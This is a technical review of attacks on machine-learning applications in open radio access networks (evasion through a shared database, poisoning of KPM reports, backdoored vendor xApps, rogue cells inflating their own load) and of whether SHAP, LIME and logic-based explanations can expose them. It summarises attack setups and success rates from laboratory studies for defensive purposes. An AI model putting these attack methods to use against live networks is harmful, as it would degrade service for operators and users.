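# Explainable AI for detecting attacks on machine learning models in open radio access networks

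## The models that run an open radio network and how they are attacked

A radio access network is the part of a mobile phone system that connects phones, cars, sensors and other devices by radio to the operator's core network, and through it to the internet. It consists mainly of base stations, each with antennas, a radio unit that sends and receives the signal, and computing equipment that decides which device may transmit, when and how fast. For decades an operator bought all of this from one manufacturer. According to *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (Kirana, Keyela and colleagues, 2026), the hardware, the software and the protocol between the radio unit and the computing equipment were all specific to the manufacturer, which tied the operator to its supplier.

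An open radio access network (O-RAN) is split into parts that come from different vendors and connect through open interfaces. Software applications control the network. Many of these applications are machine learning models, and many come from third parties. An attacker who tampers with a model's data or training can therefore make base stations malfunction.

Explainable AI techniques show why a model produced a given output, often by scoring how much each input raised or lowered it. Researchers hope these scores can show operators when a network model is under attack and why it behaves as it does. How realistic this is depends on what the models do and what an attacker can access.

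### The controllers and their applications

In February 2018, AT&T, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, NTT DOCOMO and Orange founded the O-RAN Alliance, which writes the common specifications for open radio access networks (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network*). More than 30 operators have since committed to the approach, and pilot deployments are emerging (Villa, Guerra and colleagues, 2026, *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN*).

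The specifications split the base station into a radio unit at the antenna, a distributed unit for real-time scheduling and a central unit for managing connections. Above these sit two platforms called RAN intelligent controllers (RICs). Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Telemetry to Intelligence*, describe how they share the work:

- The near-real-time RIC works in loops of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Its applications, called xApps, do things like moving a phone to another cell or dividing radio capacity among users.
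- The non-real-time RIC works in loops above 1 second, in practice often minutes or hours. Its applications, called rApps, see data from the whole network and set longer-term policy.

For control faster than 10 milliseconds, researchers have proposed a further type of application that runs on the base station itself.

The two controllers depend on each other. *Mapping the rApp Attack Surface* (Riggio, 2026) describes an rApp that collects performance data from the cells, predicts congestion and issues a policy for the near-real-time RIC to spread the load over other frequency bands. A bad decision in the non-real-time RIC therefore carries over to the near-real-time RIC.

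The near-real-time RIC also keeps its readings in a database that its xApps share. An xApp can read, write and change entries through a common programming interface called the shared data layer. Each xApp therefore need not collect its own data, but one false entry can affect every application that reads it.

### One reading on its way through the loop

A key performance measurement (KPM) is a reading that the base station reports, such as a bitrate or an error rate. Some papers call it a key performance indicator (KPI). One KPM is the uplink block error rate, the share of data blocks from a phone that arrive damaged. For *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) built a laboratory network in which this rate can be followed around the full control loop.

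The base station measures the error rate and sends it over an interface called E2 to the near-real-time RIC, where a small service processes it and stores it in the shared database. An xApp that classifies interference fetches the error rate from there, together with the signal quality, the bitrate and the coding scheme (how densely the phone packs its data and how much error protection it adds). Its small neural network takes these four readings over fifteen time windows, 60 numbers in all, and classifies them as interference or no interference. The RIC then sends a control message back to the base station. If the xApp detects no interference, the base station uses the fastest coding scheme available. Otherwise, it adapts the scheme to the conditions and gives up speed to keep errors down.

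Chiejina and colleagues timed each step in the xApp and in a second version that works on spectrograms, which are pictures of the radio signal over time and frequency.

| Step | KPMs | Spectrograms |
|---|---|---|
| Data travel from base station to RIC | 52.39 ms | 272.0 ms |
| RIC forwards data for processing | 0.02 ms | 132.68 ms |
| RIC processes and stores data | 1.07 ms | 97.02 ms |
| Model computes its answer | 2.35 ms | 44.03 ms |
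| RIC sends control decision | 0.01 ms | 0.03 ms |
| Whole loop | 55.8 ms | 545.7 ms |

Both versions finish within the 1-second limit. In the KPM loop, transport takes nearly all of the time and the neural network takes very little. Anything an operator adds before the control decision, such as a tampering check or an explanation, has to fit into the time left before the limit. An application that must act every 10 milliseconds has far less time to spare.

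### Attacks on the network and attacks on the model

Attacks on the network include jamming, in which a transmitter sends noise on the phone's frequency, and signalling storms, in which a flood of connection requests overloads the base station's control equipment. Models can help against both by acting as intrusion detectors, which flag such attacks.

An attack on a model targets the software that monitors or controls the network, which can include an intrusion detector. The attacker may falsify data while the radio signal remains normal, or may have damaged the model months earlier, during training.

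The interference experiment of Chiejina and colleagues includes both an attack on the network and an attack on the model. A transmitter jams the phone's uplink, which an xApp is meant to detect. A second, malicious xApp on the same RIC then alters the stored readings so that the classifier outputs "no interference". If only the jammer is active, the operator gets a correct alarm, and an explanation of that alarm would list the readings that raised it. If both attacks are under way, the operator gets no alarm, and an explanation of the false "no interference" output is useful only if it looks odd in some way. Success at explaining alarms about jamming or signalling storms is therefore not evidence that the same method can expose a compromised model.

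### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

In an evasion attack, the attacker slightly changes a model's input while the model is in use, causing a wrong output. Habler and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates the quality a user experiences, and an attack that causes it to rate an excellent signal as poor. The attacker replaces the input *x* with *x* + *δ* so that the model's output *f*(*x* + *δ*) differs from *f*(*x*), while keeping the size of *δ* below a budget *ε*. Results depend on this budget because a larger *ε* makes an attack easier to carry out but also easier to notice.

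Poisoning is tampering with training or stored data so that the model learns or receives something false. Riggio describes an rApp that misreports how the network responded to earlier policies. The non-real-time RIC uses those reports to improve its next policies, so the policies gradually get worse, although none is obviously malicious. The attack would be hard to detect because the harm builds up over many plausible steps, with no single intrusion to find. Riggio's account is a threat analysis, not an experiment.

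A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model during training, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) consider a vendor-supplied xApp that controls the network as well as a clean one would until an attacker inserts the trigger into the KPMs. The xApp then chooses actions that degrade service. They tested the idea offline on recorded data. Operators are exposed because they buy models that others have trained. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025) treats this as a supply-chain problem, using a traffic-steering xApp as its example.

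In practice, these attack labels overlap. A malicious xApp that overwrites a stored reading is poisoning the database, and if it calculated the change to alter the model's output, it is also carrying out an evasion attack. For a defender, it is more useful to ask when the tampering happened. If it happened while the model was in use, the input contains the false value, which a method that scores inputs could detect. Tampering during training damages the model itself, and the inputs it later receives may all be genuine.

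The threat also depends on what access an attacker can get. In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) find that the O-RAN security requirements include certificates that prove an application's identity, encrypted connections, and roles that limit which data an application may access. But they object that most RIC implementations do not monitor how an application behaves after admission, and that a carelessly defined role may grant write access where read access would be enough. They list validation of signed packages among the existing controls, whereas Riggio finds no mandatory signing requirement for rApp packages in current specifications. Both consider admission checks insufficient, since malicious logic can arrive inside a package from a trusted vendor.

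An attacker can act without installing an application on the platform. Habler and colleagues' list of possible attackers includes phone owners, who can falsify what their phones report, and outside suppliers of data or models, who may control the entire training process. An operator that shares its network with others must also consider attacks from the cells they run.

### What the demonstrations measured

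Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, were the first to mislead an interference classifier through the shared database. They installed the classifier on a laboratory RIC alongside a malicious xApp. Before the attack, the classifier was 98.5% accurate on recorded signals and 99.9% accurate on simulated ones. The stronger of two standard attack algorithms changed each pixel of the signal image by at most 4% and reduced accuracy on the simulated signals to zero. Network capacity also fell, but this loss was calculated from a network simulated in MATLAB.

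In 2024, Chiejina and colleagues tested an attack over the air with real radio equipment, using a base station, a phone stand-in and a jammer. With a perturbation budget *ε* of 0.1, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 0% for the spectrogram version and from 97.9% to 3.7% for the KPM version. During a 180-second transfer with the jammer on for the second half, throughput dropped and the error rate rose because the base station kept using a fast coding scheme despite the interference. This is good evidence that altering a database entry can degrade service, but the test's assumptions were generous to the attacker, who knew everything about the model and could write to the database. The jammer was also deliberately strong. The altered spectrogram looked visibly different even at a budget of 0.03, but no one would be checking spectrograms in a control loop that runs twice a second.

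Gajjar and colleagues assumed an attacker with no inside knowledge, who sees only the victim model's inputs and outputs and trains a copy from them. The time limit hampered this attacker too. Computing a new change for each spectrogram took 1.4 seconds with one copied model and 4 seconds with another, so 64.5% and 87.5% of the spectrograms, respectively, went through unaltered. A single change prepared in advance avoids the delay. It needs a higher budget, but the budget is only an upper limit, and the change itself can be smaller. Averaged over the copied models, prepared changes at a budget of 0.5 moved the spectrograms a distance of 0.152, compared with 0.194 for new changes at a budget of 0.2, and still reduced the classifier's accuracy slightly more. When the attacker used the most effective copy, the classifier was still 99% accurate at a budget of 0.1 and fell to 37% only at 0.5. The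 method also overcame two common defences, but needed larger changes to do so. One was distillation, a way of retraining the model that had restored accuracy to 96% and 98.3% in the 2024 experiment.

The same team attacked a power-saving rApp, which switches cells off when demand is low. On a commercial test emulator, the attack shut down two of six capacity cells during a busy hour. The remaining cells had to take on their users, and download throughput dropped suddenly.

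In the experiments on the interference classifier, the data are genuine until they reach the RIC. *KPI Poisoning* (Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the RIC is sound but receives false reports, because an attacker has compromised a base station component or altered the traffic on the E2 interface. Despite the paper's title, the attacker tampers with data while the models are in use and does not change the training data. The team emulated 50 devices and three base stations for three hours and replaced some devices' readings with values drawn from the same devices' statistics, inflated by 20 to 50%.

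They judged the likely severity for six uses of the RIC without measuring the effect on a network, and rated traffic steering and energy saving "high" because errors there can cut users off. In their detection tests, a neural network that examines sequences of reports caught between 62% and 99% of the false ones, doing better with longer sequences and cruder falsification. It needed 40 to 50 milliseconds, which would nearly double the 56-millisecond KPM loop described above. That is acceptable at a limit of 1 second but impossible at 10 milliseconds. The false values were random, so these detection rates do not cover an attacker who shapes the values to fool a particular model, who might be harder to catch.

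Money is the motive in the scenario of Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues (2025), in *Rogue Cell*. Several companies run cells in one shared network, and each earns more when its cells serve more devices. Four xApps steer the traffic:

1. One stores the readings from cells and devices.
2. One picks out devices with poor service.
3. One predicts the quality each of those devices would get from neighbouring cells.
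4. One decides on the move.

The rogue cell reports readings chosen to make the quality predictor overrate it.

The researchers connected a simulator of a network with six cells and 50 moving devices to the O-RAN Software Community's open-source RIC software. The attacker's cell served 4.27 devices on average when it reported honestly and 10.61 during the attack. The increase is given as "248.5% greater" in the paper's abstract, but 10.61 is about 2.5 times 4.27, an increase of roughly 148%. The average for a neighbouring cell fell from 14.34 devices to 8.21, and to 7.23 when two cells cheated at once. The detector, which learns what honest reports from each cell look like in the context of the whole network, classified 99.2% of the test reports correctly and missed none of the malicious ones. It was tested on only one type of attack in a small simulation, so the result is best read as proof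 that the manipulation leaves traces.

All these results come from laboratories, emulators or simulators, not commercial networks. Gajjar and colleagues cite a real malware attack on the South Korean operator SK Telecom that leaked 26.96 million user data records. The incident supports the first step of the threat model, getting inside, but not the later step of tampering with a controller's data. The experiments also leave parts of the system largely untested. Villa and colleagues compared the published threat lists with the experimental literature and found little or no experimental work on the dozens of listed threats to the distributed unit, the management layer and the cloud platform.

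### Three uses for an explanation

An operator with a misbehaving network could want three different things from an explanation.

An explanation of a model's output might reveal that something is wrong even when the output looks normal. In the interference case, the classifier answers "no interference", but the scores for how much each input contributed might be unusual, for instance if the answer suddenly depends on one reading that usually hardly matters. To prevent a harmful control action, this warning has to arrive within the control loop.

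An explanation might show which input or model is responsible. A bad handover in the traffic-steering chain could start with the quality predictor, the xApp that makes the final decision, or a false report from a cell. The operator needs to know which one caused it, and can usually wait a little longer for the answer.

An explanation might justify a response to a detected attack. Alimohammadi and colleagues mark each message as benign or poisoned. They mention discarding the report and notifying the management system, but don't specify what the receiving xApps should do. More disruptive responses, such as excluding a partner company's cell or withdrawing a vendor's xApp, interrupt service and may start a dispute, so the operator needs reasons that will convince someone outside the control room.

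Ordinary detectors already do some of this without an explanation method. The detector for poisoned reports flags a problem, and the one for rogue cells also identifies the cell, but not which of the 11 features it monitors for that cell is false. An explanation method is worth adding if it warns of attacks that these detectors miss, locates the fault more precisely, or gives the operator better grounds for acting.

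## How the explanation methods work and what theory says they can show

An operator needs to know which inputs led to a model's output in order to warn of an attack, locate a fault or justify a response. Most explanation methods show this with an attribution, which gives each input feature a score for how much it raised or lowered the output. A feature is one number in the input, such as the block error rate in one time window. The software that computes the scores is called an explainer. The survey *Explainable AI in 6G O-RAN* (Brik, Chergui and colleagues, 2023) gives attribution as an example of how to make a closed model understandable to network operators.

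### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is the best-known attribution method. It adapts a 1953 result by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who worked out a fair way to divide a team's earnings among its members. SHAP treats the features as the team, and the difference between the model's output and its average output on ordinary data as the earnings.

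The explainer first needs a value *v*(*S*) for every set *S* of features, which stands for the model's output when only those features are available. In the formula given by Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025), in *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, this is the output of a model trained on those features alone. Training a new model for every set is rarely practical, so the usual software keeps the original model. It holds the features in *S* at their actual values, fills in the others from a background dataset of ordinary inputs, and averages the outputs. The attribution of feature *i* is then

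φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *F* is the set of all features, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is the change in output when feature *i* joins the set. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. So φᵢ is the average change that feature *i* makes, over every order in which the explainer could add the features.

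*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) names four properties that only this formula satisfies:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the difference between this output and the average one.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set get the same attribution.
- Null player: a feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

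Efficiency, also called local accuracy, puts the attributions on the same scale as the output. According to *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), this makes them easier to interpret.

### A storm detector with two readings

Suppose a detector for signalling storms uses two readings, A and B, and raises an alarm when its score exceeds 0.5. The table gives its score during a storm before and after an attacker alters B.

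| Features available | Score in a storm | Score after the attacker alters B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.1 |

There are two possible orders. In the storm, if A comes first it adds 0.4, and B then adds another 0.4. If B comes first it adds 0.2, and A then adds 0.6. A's attribution is the average of 0.4 and 0.6, which is 0.5. B's is the average of 0.4 and 0.2, which is 0.3. The two attributions sum to 0.8, the rise from the average score of 0.1 to the actual score of 0.9.

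*InstaSHAP* (2025) explains this differently, by separating individual effects from joint ones. A alone is worth 0.4, B alone is worth 0.2, and the two together are worth a further 0.2, which the Shapley value splits equally between them.

After the attack, the detector outputs 0.1 and raises no alarm. If A comes first, it still raises the output by 0.4, and B then lowers it by 0.4. If B comes first, it lowers the output by 0.1, and A then raises it by 0.1. Averaging the two orders gives A an attribution of +0.25 and B one of −0.25. In a quiet cell, with both readings at their typical values, both attributions would be close to zero. Here the output looks normal only because two sizeable attributions cancel out, so attributions might reveal an evasion attack that the output does not.

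The efficiency property partly supports this hope. If an attack lowers the output by 0.8, the sum of the attributions must also fall by 0.8. In the example, A's attribution falls by 0.25 and B's by 0.55. An attacker therefore cannot change the output without changing at least one attribution.

But the operator never sees what the attributions would have been without the attack. The operator can only compare the observed attributions with those that normal traffic usually produces, and the formula doesn't guarantee that an attack will look unusual beside them. A cell that is busy in A and quiet in B might produce attributions of +0.25 and −0.25 every evening. In a model with 60 inputs, a shift of 0.8 could be spread across the inputs at little more than 0.01 each.

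The explainer would also have to run on outputs that look normal. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani explain alarms from a 5G intrusion detector, mainly the correct ones, and leave out missed attacks, reasoning that an operator cannot act on something nobody has noticed. This makes sense for explaining attacks on the network, but an evasion attack on the detector produces the missed attacks that their method leaves out.

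### LIME, permutation importance, integrated gradients and attention

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the model near one input with a much simpler one. It creates many variations of the input, runs the model on each and fits a linear equation to the outputs, giving more weight to variations closer to the original. The coefficients of the equation are the attributions.

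In the storm example, LIME could fit its equation to the four scores in the middle column of the table. If all four have equal weight, A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.3, as with SHAP. If the "neither" row, which is furthest from the real input, has almost no weight, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4. The user chooses the weighting, and no rule determines the right one. The equation may also not match the model exactly. With equal weights, it gives 0.85 for an input that the detector scores at 0.9. Because LIME varies the input at random, two runs on the same input can give different attributions.

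Permutation importance measures how much a model depends on a feature across a whole dataset. The explainer shuffles one feature's values among the test examples and records how much the model's accuracy falls. The result describes the model in general, so it can't flag a single altered report. An operator could use it to compare a vendor's updated xApp with the previous version, but could miss a backdoor because clean test data would not contain the trigger.

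Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input, such as one with every reading at its typical value, and moves in a straight line to the actual input. At each small step, the explainer computes the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each feature changes. A feature's attribution is the distance it moved multiplied by its average gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

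Here *x* is the actual input, *x*′ the baseline and α the fraction of the path covered. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for *x* and *x*′. If the storm score followed the smooth function 0.1 + 0.4*a* + 0.2*b* + 0.2*ab*, with *a* and *b* moving from 0 to 1, A would again get 0.5 and B 0.3. The method doesn't suit models built from decision trees, because their output changes in jumps. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani left it out of their study because the versions for such models are approximations.

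Some neural networks contain attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input, such as successive time windows, as a weighted average. These attention weights do not reliably show which windows mattered, because each weight applies to an internal vector that may already mix information from several windows. The weights also have no sign, so they do not show whether a window raised or lowered the score. In the attacked storm detector, attention could give B a large weight without showing the operator that B was pulling the score down.

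### Logic-based explanations

A logic-based explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal if removing any value from it breaks the guarantee. This type of explanation does not include scores.

VoTE-XAI finds such sets for tree ensembles, models that combine the results of many decision trees. It starts with all the feature values and removes them one at a time, putting a value back if the remaining ones no longer guarantee the output. It checks this using abstract interpretation, a technique for reasoning about whole ranges of inputs at once, so it doesn't need to try every possible input.

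Suppose a detector raises an alarm when connection requests are high and either failed connections or memory use is high too, and all three are high at the moment of the alarm. VoTE-XAI must keep connection requests in the explanation, because without them there might be no alarm. It can remove failed connections, because high requests and high memory use are enough, but it must then keep memory use. The explanation is "requests and memory". If VoTE-XAI had tried to remove memory use first, the explanation would have been "requests and failed connections". Both are correct and minimal, so a single explanation may leave out a feature that matters just as much as those it includes.

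The same method can explain why there was no alarm. If an attacker's altered value of B were enough to keep the storm score low whatever the value of A, the explanation would contain B alone. The operator would then know that the "no storm" output depends on B, but not whether the reading of B is false.

### Access and cost

The methods differ in what they need from the model and in how their cost grows with the number of features, *p*.

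| Method | Access to the model | Cost as features multiply |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, exact | Inputs and outputs, plus background data | 2ᵖ sets of features |
| SHAP, sampled | Inputs and outputs, plus background data | The user sets the number of runs; more features make the same number less accurate |
| SHAP for trees | The trees themselves | Depends mainly on the number and depth of the trees |
| LIME | Inputs and outputs | The user sets the number of runs; more features need more |
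| Permutation importance | Inputs and outputs, plus labelled test data | At least *p* passes through the test data |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients, so the model's internals | A fixed number of steps, each covering all features |
| Attention weights | Internals of a model with attention layers | Almost nothing, since the model computes them anyway |
| VoTE-XAI | The full tree ensemble | One check per feature for one explanation; the number of different explanations can grow exponentially |

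Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as the number of inputs grows. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) classes the calculation as NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every model. Chiejina and colleagues' interference classifier takes 60 numbers as input, which can form more than a billion billion sets. At the 2.35 milliseconds they measured per classification, running the model once for each set would take about 86 million years. If the explainer treats each of the four KPMs as a single feature across all fifteen time windows, there are only 16 sets, but the explanation no longer shows which window mattered. The computing time of logic-based methods also depends on the model. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) report fast algorithms for several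 families of model and proofs that the task is computationally hard for others.

Operators of open networks often buy their xApps, and a vendor may not want to share a model's trees or neural network weights. That leaves only the explanation methods that need just inputs and outputs. These methods still need permission to run the model on thousands of synthetic inputs. An attacker with that permission could train a copy of the model, as Gajjar and colleagues did, so an operator would have to protect the explainer's access as carefully as the model.

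### Baselines and missing features

Although only one formula satisfies Shapley's four properties, the result depends on *v*, and there are several ways to define it.

One choice that affects the attributions is the background data. Suppose the storm detector's average score is 0.1 for night-time traffic and 0.6 for busy evening traffic. The attributions for a score of 0.9 then sum to 0.8 against the night-time background but only 0.3 against the evening one. For the attacked score of 0.1, the sum changes from 0 to −0.5. Two sets of attributions are comparable only if the explainer used the same background for both.

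Another choice is how to fill in the missing features when features are correlated. Suppose the detector uses only feature A, and feature B is an exact copy of A. The detector's average score is 0.1 and its current score is 0.9.

- The marginal approach fills in missing features without regard to the known ones. A gets 0.8 and B gets 0.
- The conditional approach fills in missing features with values that fit the known ones. Since B reveals A, each gets 0.4.

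The marginal result describes what the model computes, while the conditional result describes what information each feature carries and would lead an operator to check B, which cannot affect this detector. However, the marginal approach runs the model on inputs in which A is high and its copy is low. Such inputs never occurred in training, so the model's outputs on them may mean little. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* finds that the marginal approach now dominates in research and in the most common software.

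### The case against Shapley values

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have argued since 2023 that even exact Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports cases in which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value.

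Létoffé and colleagues give a small example with two features, each either 0 or 1.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

Both features are 1 in the input being explained, so the output is 1. Feature 1 alone guarantees this, whatever the value of feature 2. The average output over the four rows is 0.75. If feature 1 comes first, it raises the expected output by 0.25 and feature 2 adds nothing. If feature 2 comes first, it raises the expected output by 0.5, to 1.25, and feature 1 then lowers it by 0.25. Averaged over the two orders, feature 1 gets 0 and feature 2 gets 0.25.

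*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no variables. For 61.7% of them, Shapley values ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one on at least one input. This happened in about 10% of the roughly one million combinations of function and input, and an irrelevant feature ranked first in fewer than 0.2% of them. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for functions of arbitrarily many variables.

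Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, also examined two published decision trees and found the fault in 19.7% of possible inputs for one and about 17% for the other. Both rates are calculated as if every combination of feature values were equally likely. In a radio network, some combinations are common and others never occur, so the rate for real traffic could be higher or lower.

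Their paper also shows that, when features have a limited set of values, a feature is relevant exactly when it appears in some minimal adversarial change (one that flips the output with no unnecessary alterations). So if an attacker flips an output by altering a single reading, that reading must be relevant to the false output, because restoring it would flip the output back, though its Shapley value could still be zero. The result doesn't cover KPMs directly, since many of them vary continuously and an evasion attack has to stay within a budget, but it gives a reason to prefer a logic-based method for locating an altered input.

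*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the fault to SHAP's definition of *v* as an average output, not to Shapley's formula. Létoffé and colleagues instead set *v*(*S*) to 1 if the features in *S* guarantee the output and to 0 if they don't. In the two-feature example, feature 1 then gets a score of 1 and feature 2 gets 0. No fast exact algorithm exists for the corrected scores, so their software estimates them by sampling.

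On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between the five features that each method ranked highest ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset on iris flowers. The paper describes this as "essentially no correlation", which seems too strong for the simpler datasets. Disagreement alone doesn't show which ranking is more useful to a person.

### The defenders' reply

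Létoffé and colleagues argue that SHAP's popularity cannot establish its rigour. They are right on this point, because a citation count doesn't measure how often the explanations were correct. The researchers they quote defend SHAP by pointing to its part in discoveries reported in leading journals and to more than 34,000 citations of the original paper.

A better defence is that SHAP measures something other than relevance. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that explanations are statistics of complicated functions, and that people must think carefully about what each statistic means. On this view, the attributions in the two-feature example are correct. Feature 2 gets 0.25 because learning its value raises the expected output when feature 1 is unknown, but this number does not show which feature fixes the output.

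Huang and Marques-Silva reply to this objection that if a feature can neither keep nor change an output and still gets the largest score, people will draw the wrong conclusion whatever the score measures. They add that early advocates of Shapley-based explanations promised that a feature without influence would get a score of zero. Their first experiments suggested that using a different baseline makes the problem worse.

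Both sides can be right, because the dispute is about what people may conclude from the scores. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) give some conditions for drawing valid conclusions. Similar inputs have similar SHAP values only if the model's output is stable in that region. A plot of SHAP values against a feature shows how the output responds to that feature only if the model is additive, meaning that each feature contributes separately. In one example, a model predicts a patient's risk of heart disease. Among similar patients, the SHAP value for age rises with age, but raising this patient's age lowers the predicted risk because the SHAP values of other features also change. The researchers propose that anyone who supplies an explanation should include a card stating which conclusions it supports.

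Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for fairly rich types of model, including neural networks, SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. They suggest that once the question is specific, simply running the model several times can work better. An operator who wants to know whether one suspicious reading is holding a score down can replace it with a typical value and run the model again, which takes one run per reading. In the attacked storm example, replacing B raises the score from 0.1 to about 0.5.

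How much these objections matter depends on what the explanation is used for. A warning system needs attributions to look different under attack, which they can do even if they rank the features badly. Locating the altered input depends on the ranking, so the objections apply fully to that use.

### Why KPMs make the problem sharper

KPMs are strongly correlated because they describe the same radio link. The base station chooses a coding scheme to suit the signal quality, the bitrate depends on the coding scheme, and the error rate depends on both the scheme and the signal. The interference classifier also takes fifteen consecutive values of each KPM, and neighbouring values are usually close. Other telecom data, such as traffic-flow features, can overlap and cause the same difficulty. In one of the 5G datasets that Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani used, "Rate" and "Load" are the same quantity,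 total bytes are the sum of two other features, and the number of hops is 255 minus another feature.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking can at once reflect the model, order all the features, and stay the same when the model is retrained. Two correlated features can carry almost the same information, so the trained model may rely on either one. Retraining on the same data with a different random seed can produce an equally good model that ranks them in the opposite order, in the worst case half of the time. Their survey found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

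They show that in gradient-boosted trees, the type of model in Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani's detector, the feature that the first tree happens to use can get up to 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of a feature correlated with it. Here ρ is the correlation between the two features, and at ρ = 0.9 the factor is about 5.3.

Caraker and colleagues stress that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values, and that the limit applies to any attribution method that explains a single model. The theorem concerns importance across a dataset, so it doesn't directly describe the attributions for one output. But a monitor that learns which KPMs usually matter relies on this kind of average. If a vendor routinely retrains an xApp, importance may shift from bitrate to coding scheme, and the monitor could report an attack that never happened.

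The proposed remedy is to average the SHAP values of at least 25 separately trained models, which brings the rate of reversals below 1% and ranks interchangeable features as tied. An operator with a single vendor-supplied model can't do this. It could add up the attributions within each group of related KPMs, but then it couldn't tell which reading in the group is false.

Correlation also helps the defender. If an attacker alters only the error rate, that rate is no longer consistent with the signal quality and the coding scheme. A detector can detect this by checking whether the readings agree, without explaining any model. The detector in the rogue cell experiment works this way.

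### An attribution is not a cause

An attribution describes how a model arrived at its output. Suppose a jammer raises the error rate, the base station switches to a slower coding scheme, and the bitrate drops. A classifier may detect the jamming mainly from the bitrate, so the bitrate gets the highest attribution, even though it is only a symptom of the jamming. An evasion attack could change the stored bitrate back to its normal value, which would stop the alarm but not the jamming.

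Günther and colleagues list the belief that SHAP reveals real-world causes as a common misinterpretation. The confusion is understandable, because the creators of SHAP favoured the marginal approach for its causal interpretation. But that interpretation covers only how changing an input affects the model's output, not what happens in the network.

The same caution applies to an altered reading. In the storm example, the attribution of −0.25 shows that B lowered the score, but not whether an attacker changed B, a measurement failed or the cell really was quiet in that respect. To find out, the operator needs evidence from outside the model, such as a log of which xApp last wrote to the database entry, or a second measurement of the same quantity.

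If the attacker instead tampered with the training data, the attribution could correctly describe how a damaged model uses a true reading, and checking the reading would reveal no error.

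## Experiments that use unusual attributions as an alarm

Researchers have to measure whether altered inputs produce unusual attributions, because they can't determine this from theory. They record a model's attributions on normal traffic, alter some inputs until the model gets them wrong, and check whether the attributions for the altered inputs stand out from the recorded ones.

The idea comes from image recognition. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, computed SHAP values for the internal layers of image classifiers and trained another neural network to use those values to tell altered pictures from genuine ones. This second network was highly accurate on two standard image datasets, even when the alterations came from different attack methods.

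An xApp may receive only a few numbers, which leaves much less room for a telltale pattern in the attributions. *Robust Intrusion Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Güvenç Paltun, Fuladi and El Malki, 2025), a study from Ericsson Research, tested unusual attributions as an alarm on an O-RAN intrusion detector with five inputs.

### A signalling storm in a test network

The detector looks for signalling storms. To connect, a phone sends the base station a request. The base station sets resources aside, replies with the settings and waits for the phone to confirm. In a signalling storm, a malicious phone sends one request after another and never confirms.

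Nguyen, El Malki and Rebecchi (2025), in *RRC Signaling Storm Detection in O-RAN*, used the same test software and attack rate. Their base station had room for 16 connections and waited 2.7 seconds for each confirmation. At 132 requests per second, the 16 places should have filled in 0.12 seconds; in the experiment they took 0.146 seconds. After that, no new phone could connect until a timer ran out, and the attacker took each freed place almost at once. The base station was available about 4% of the time.

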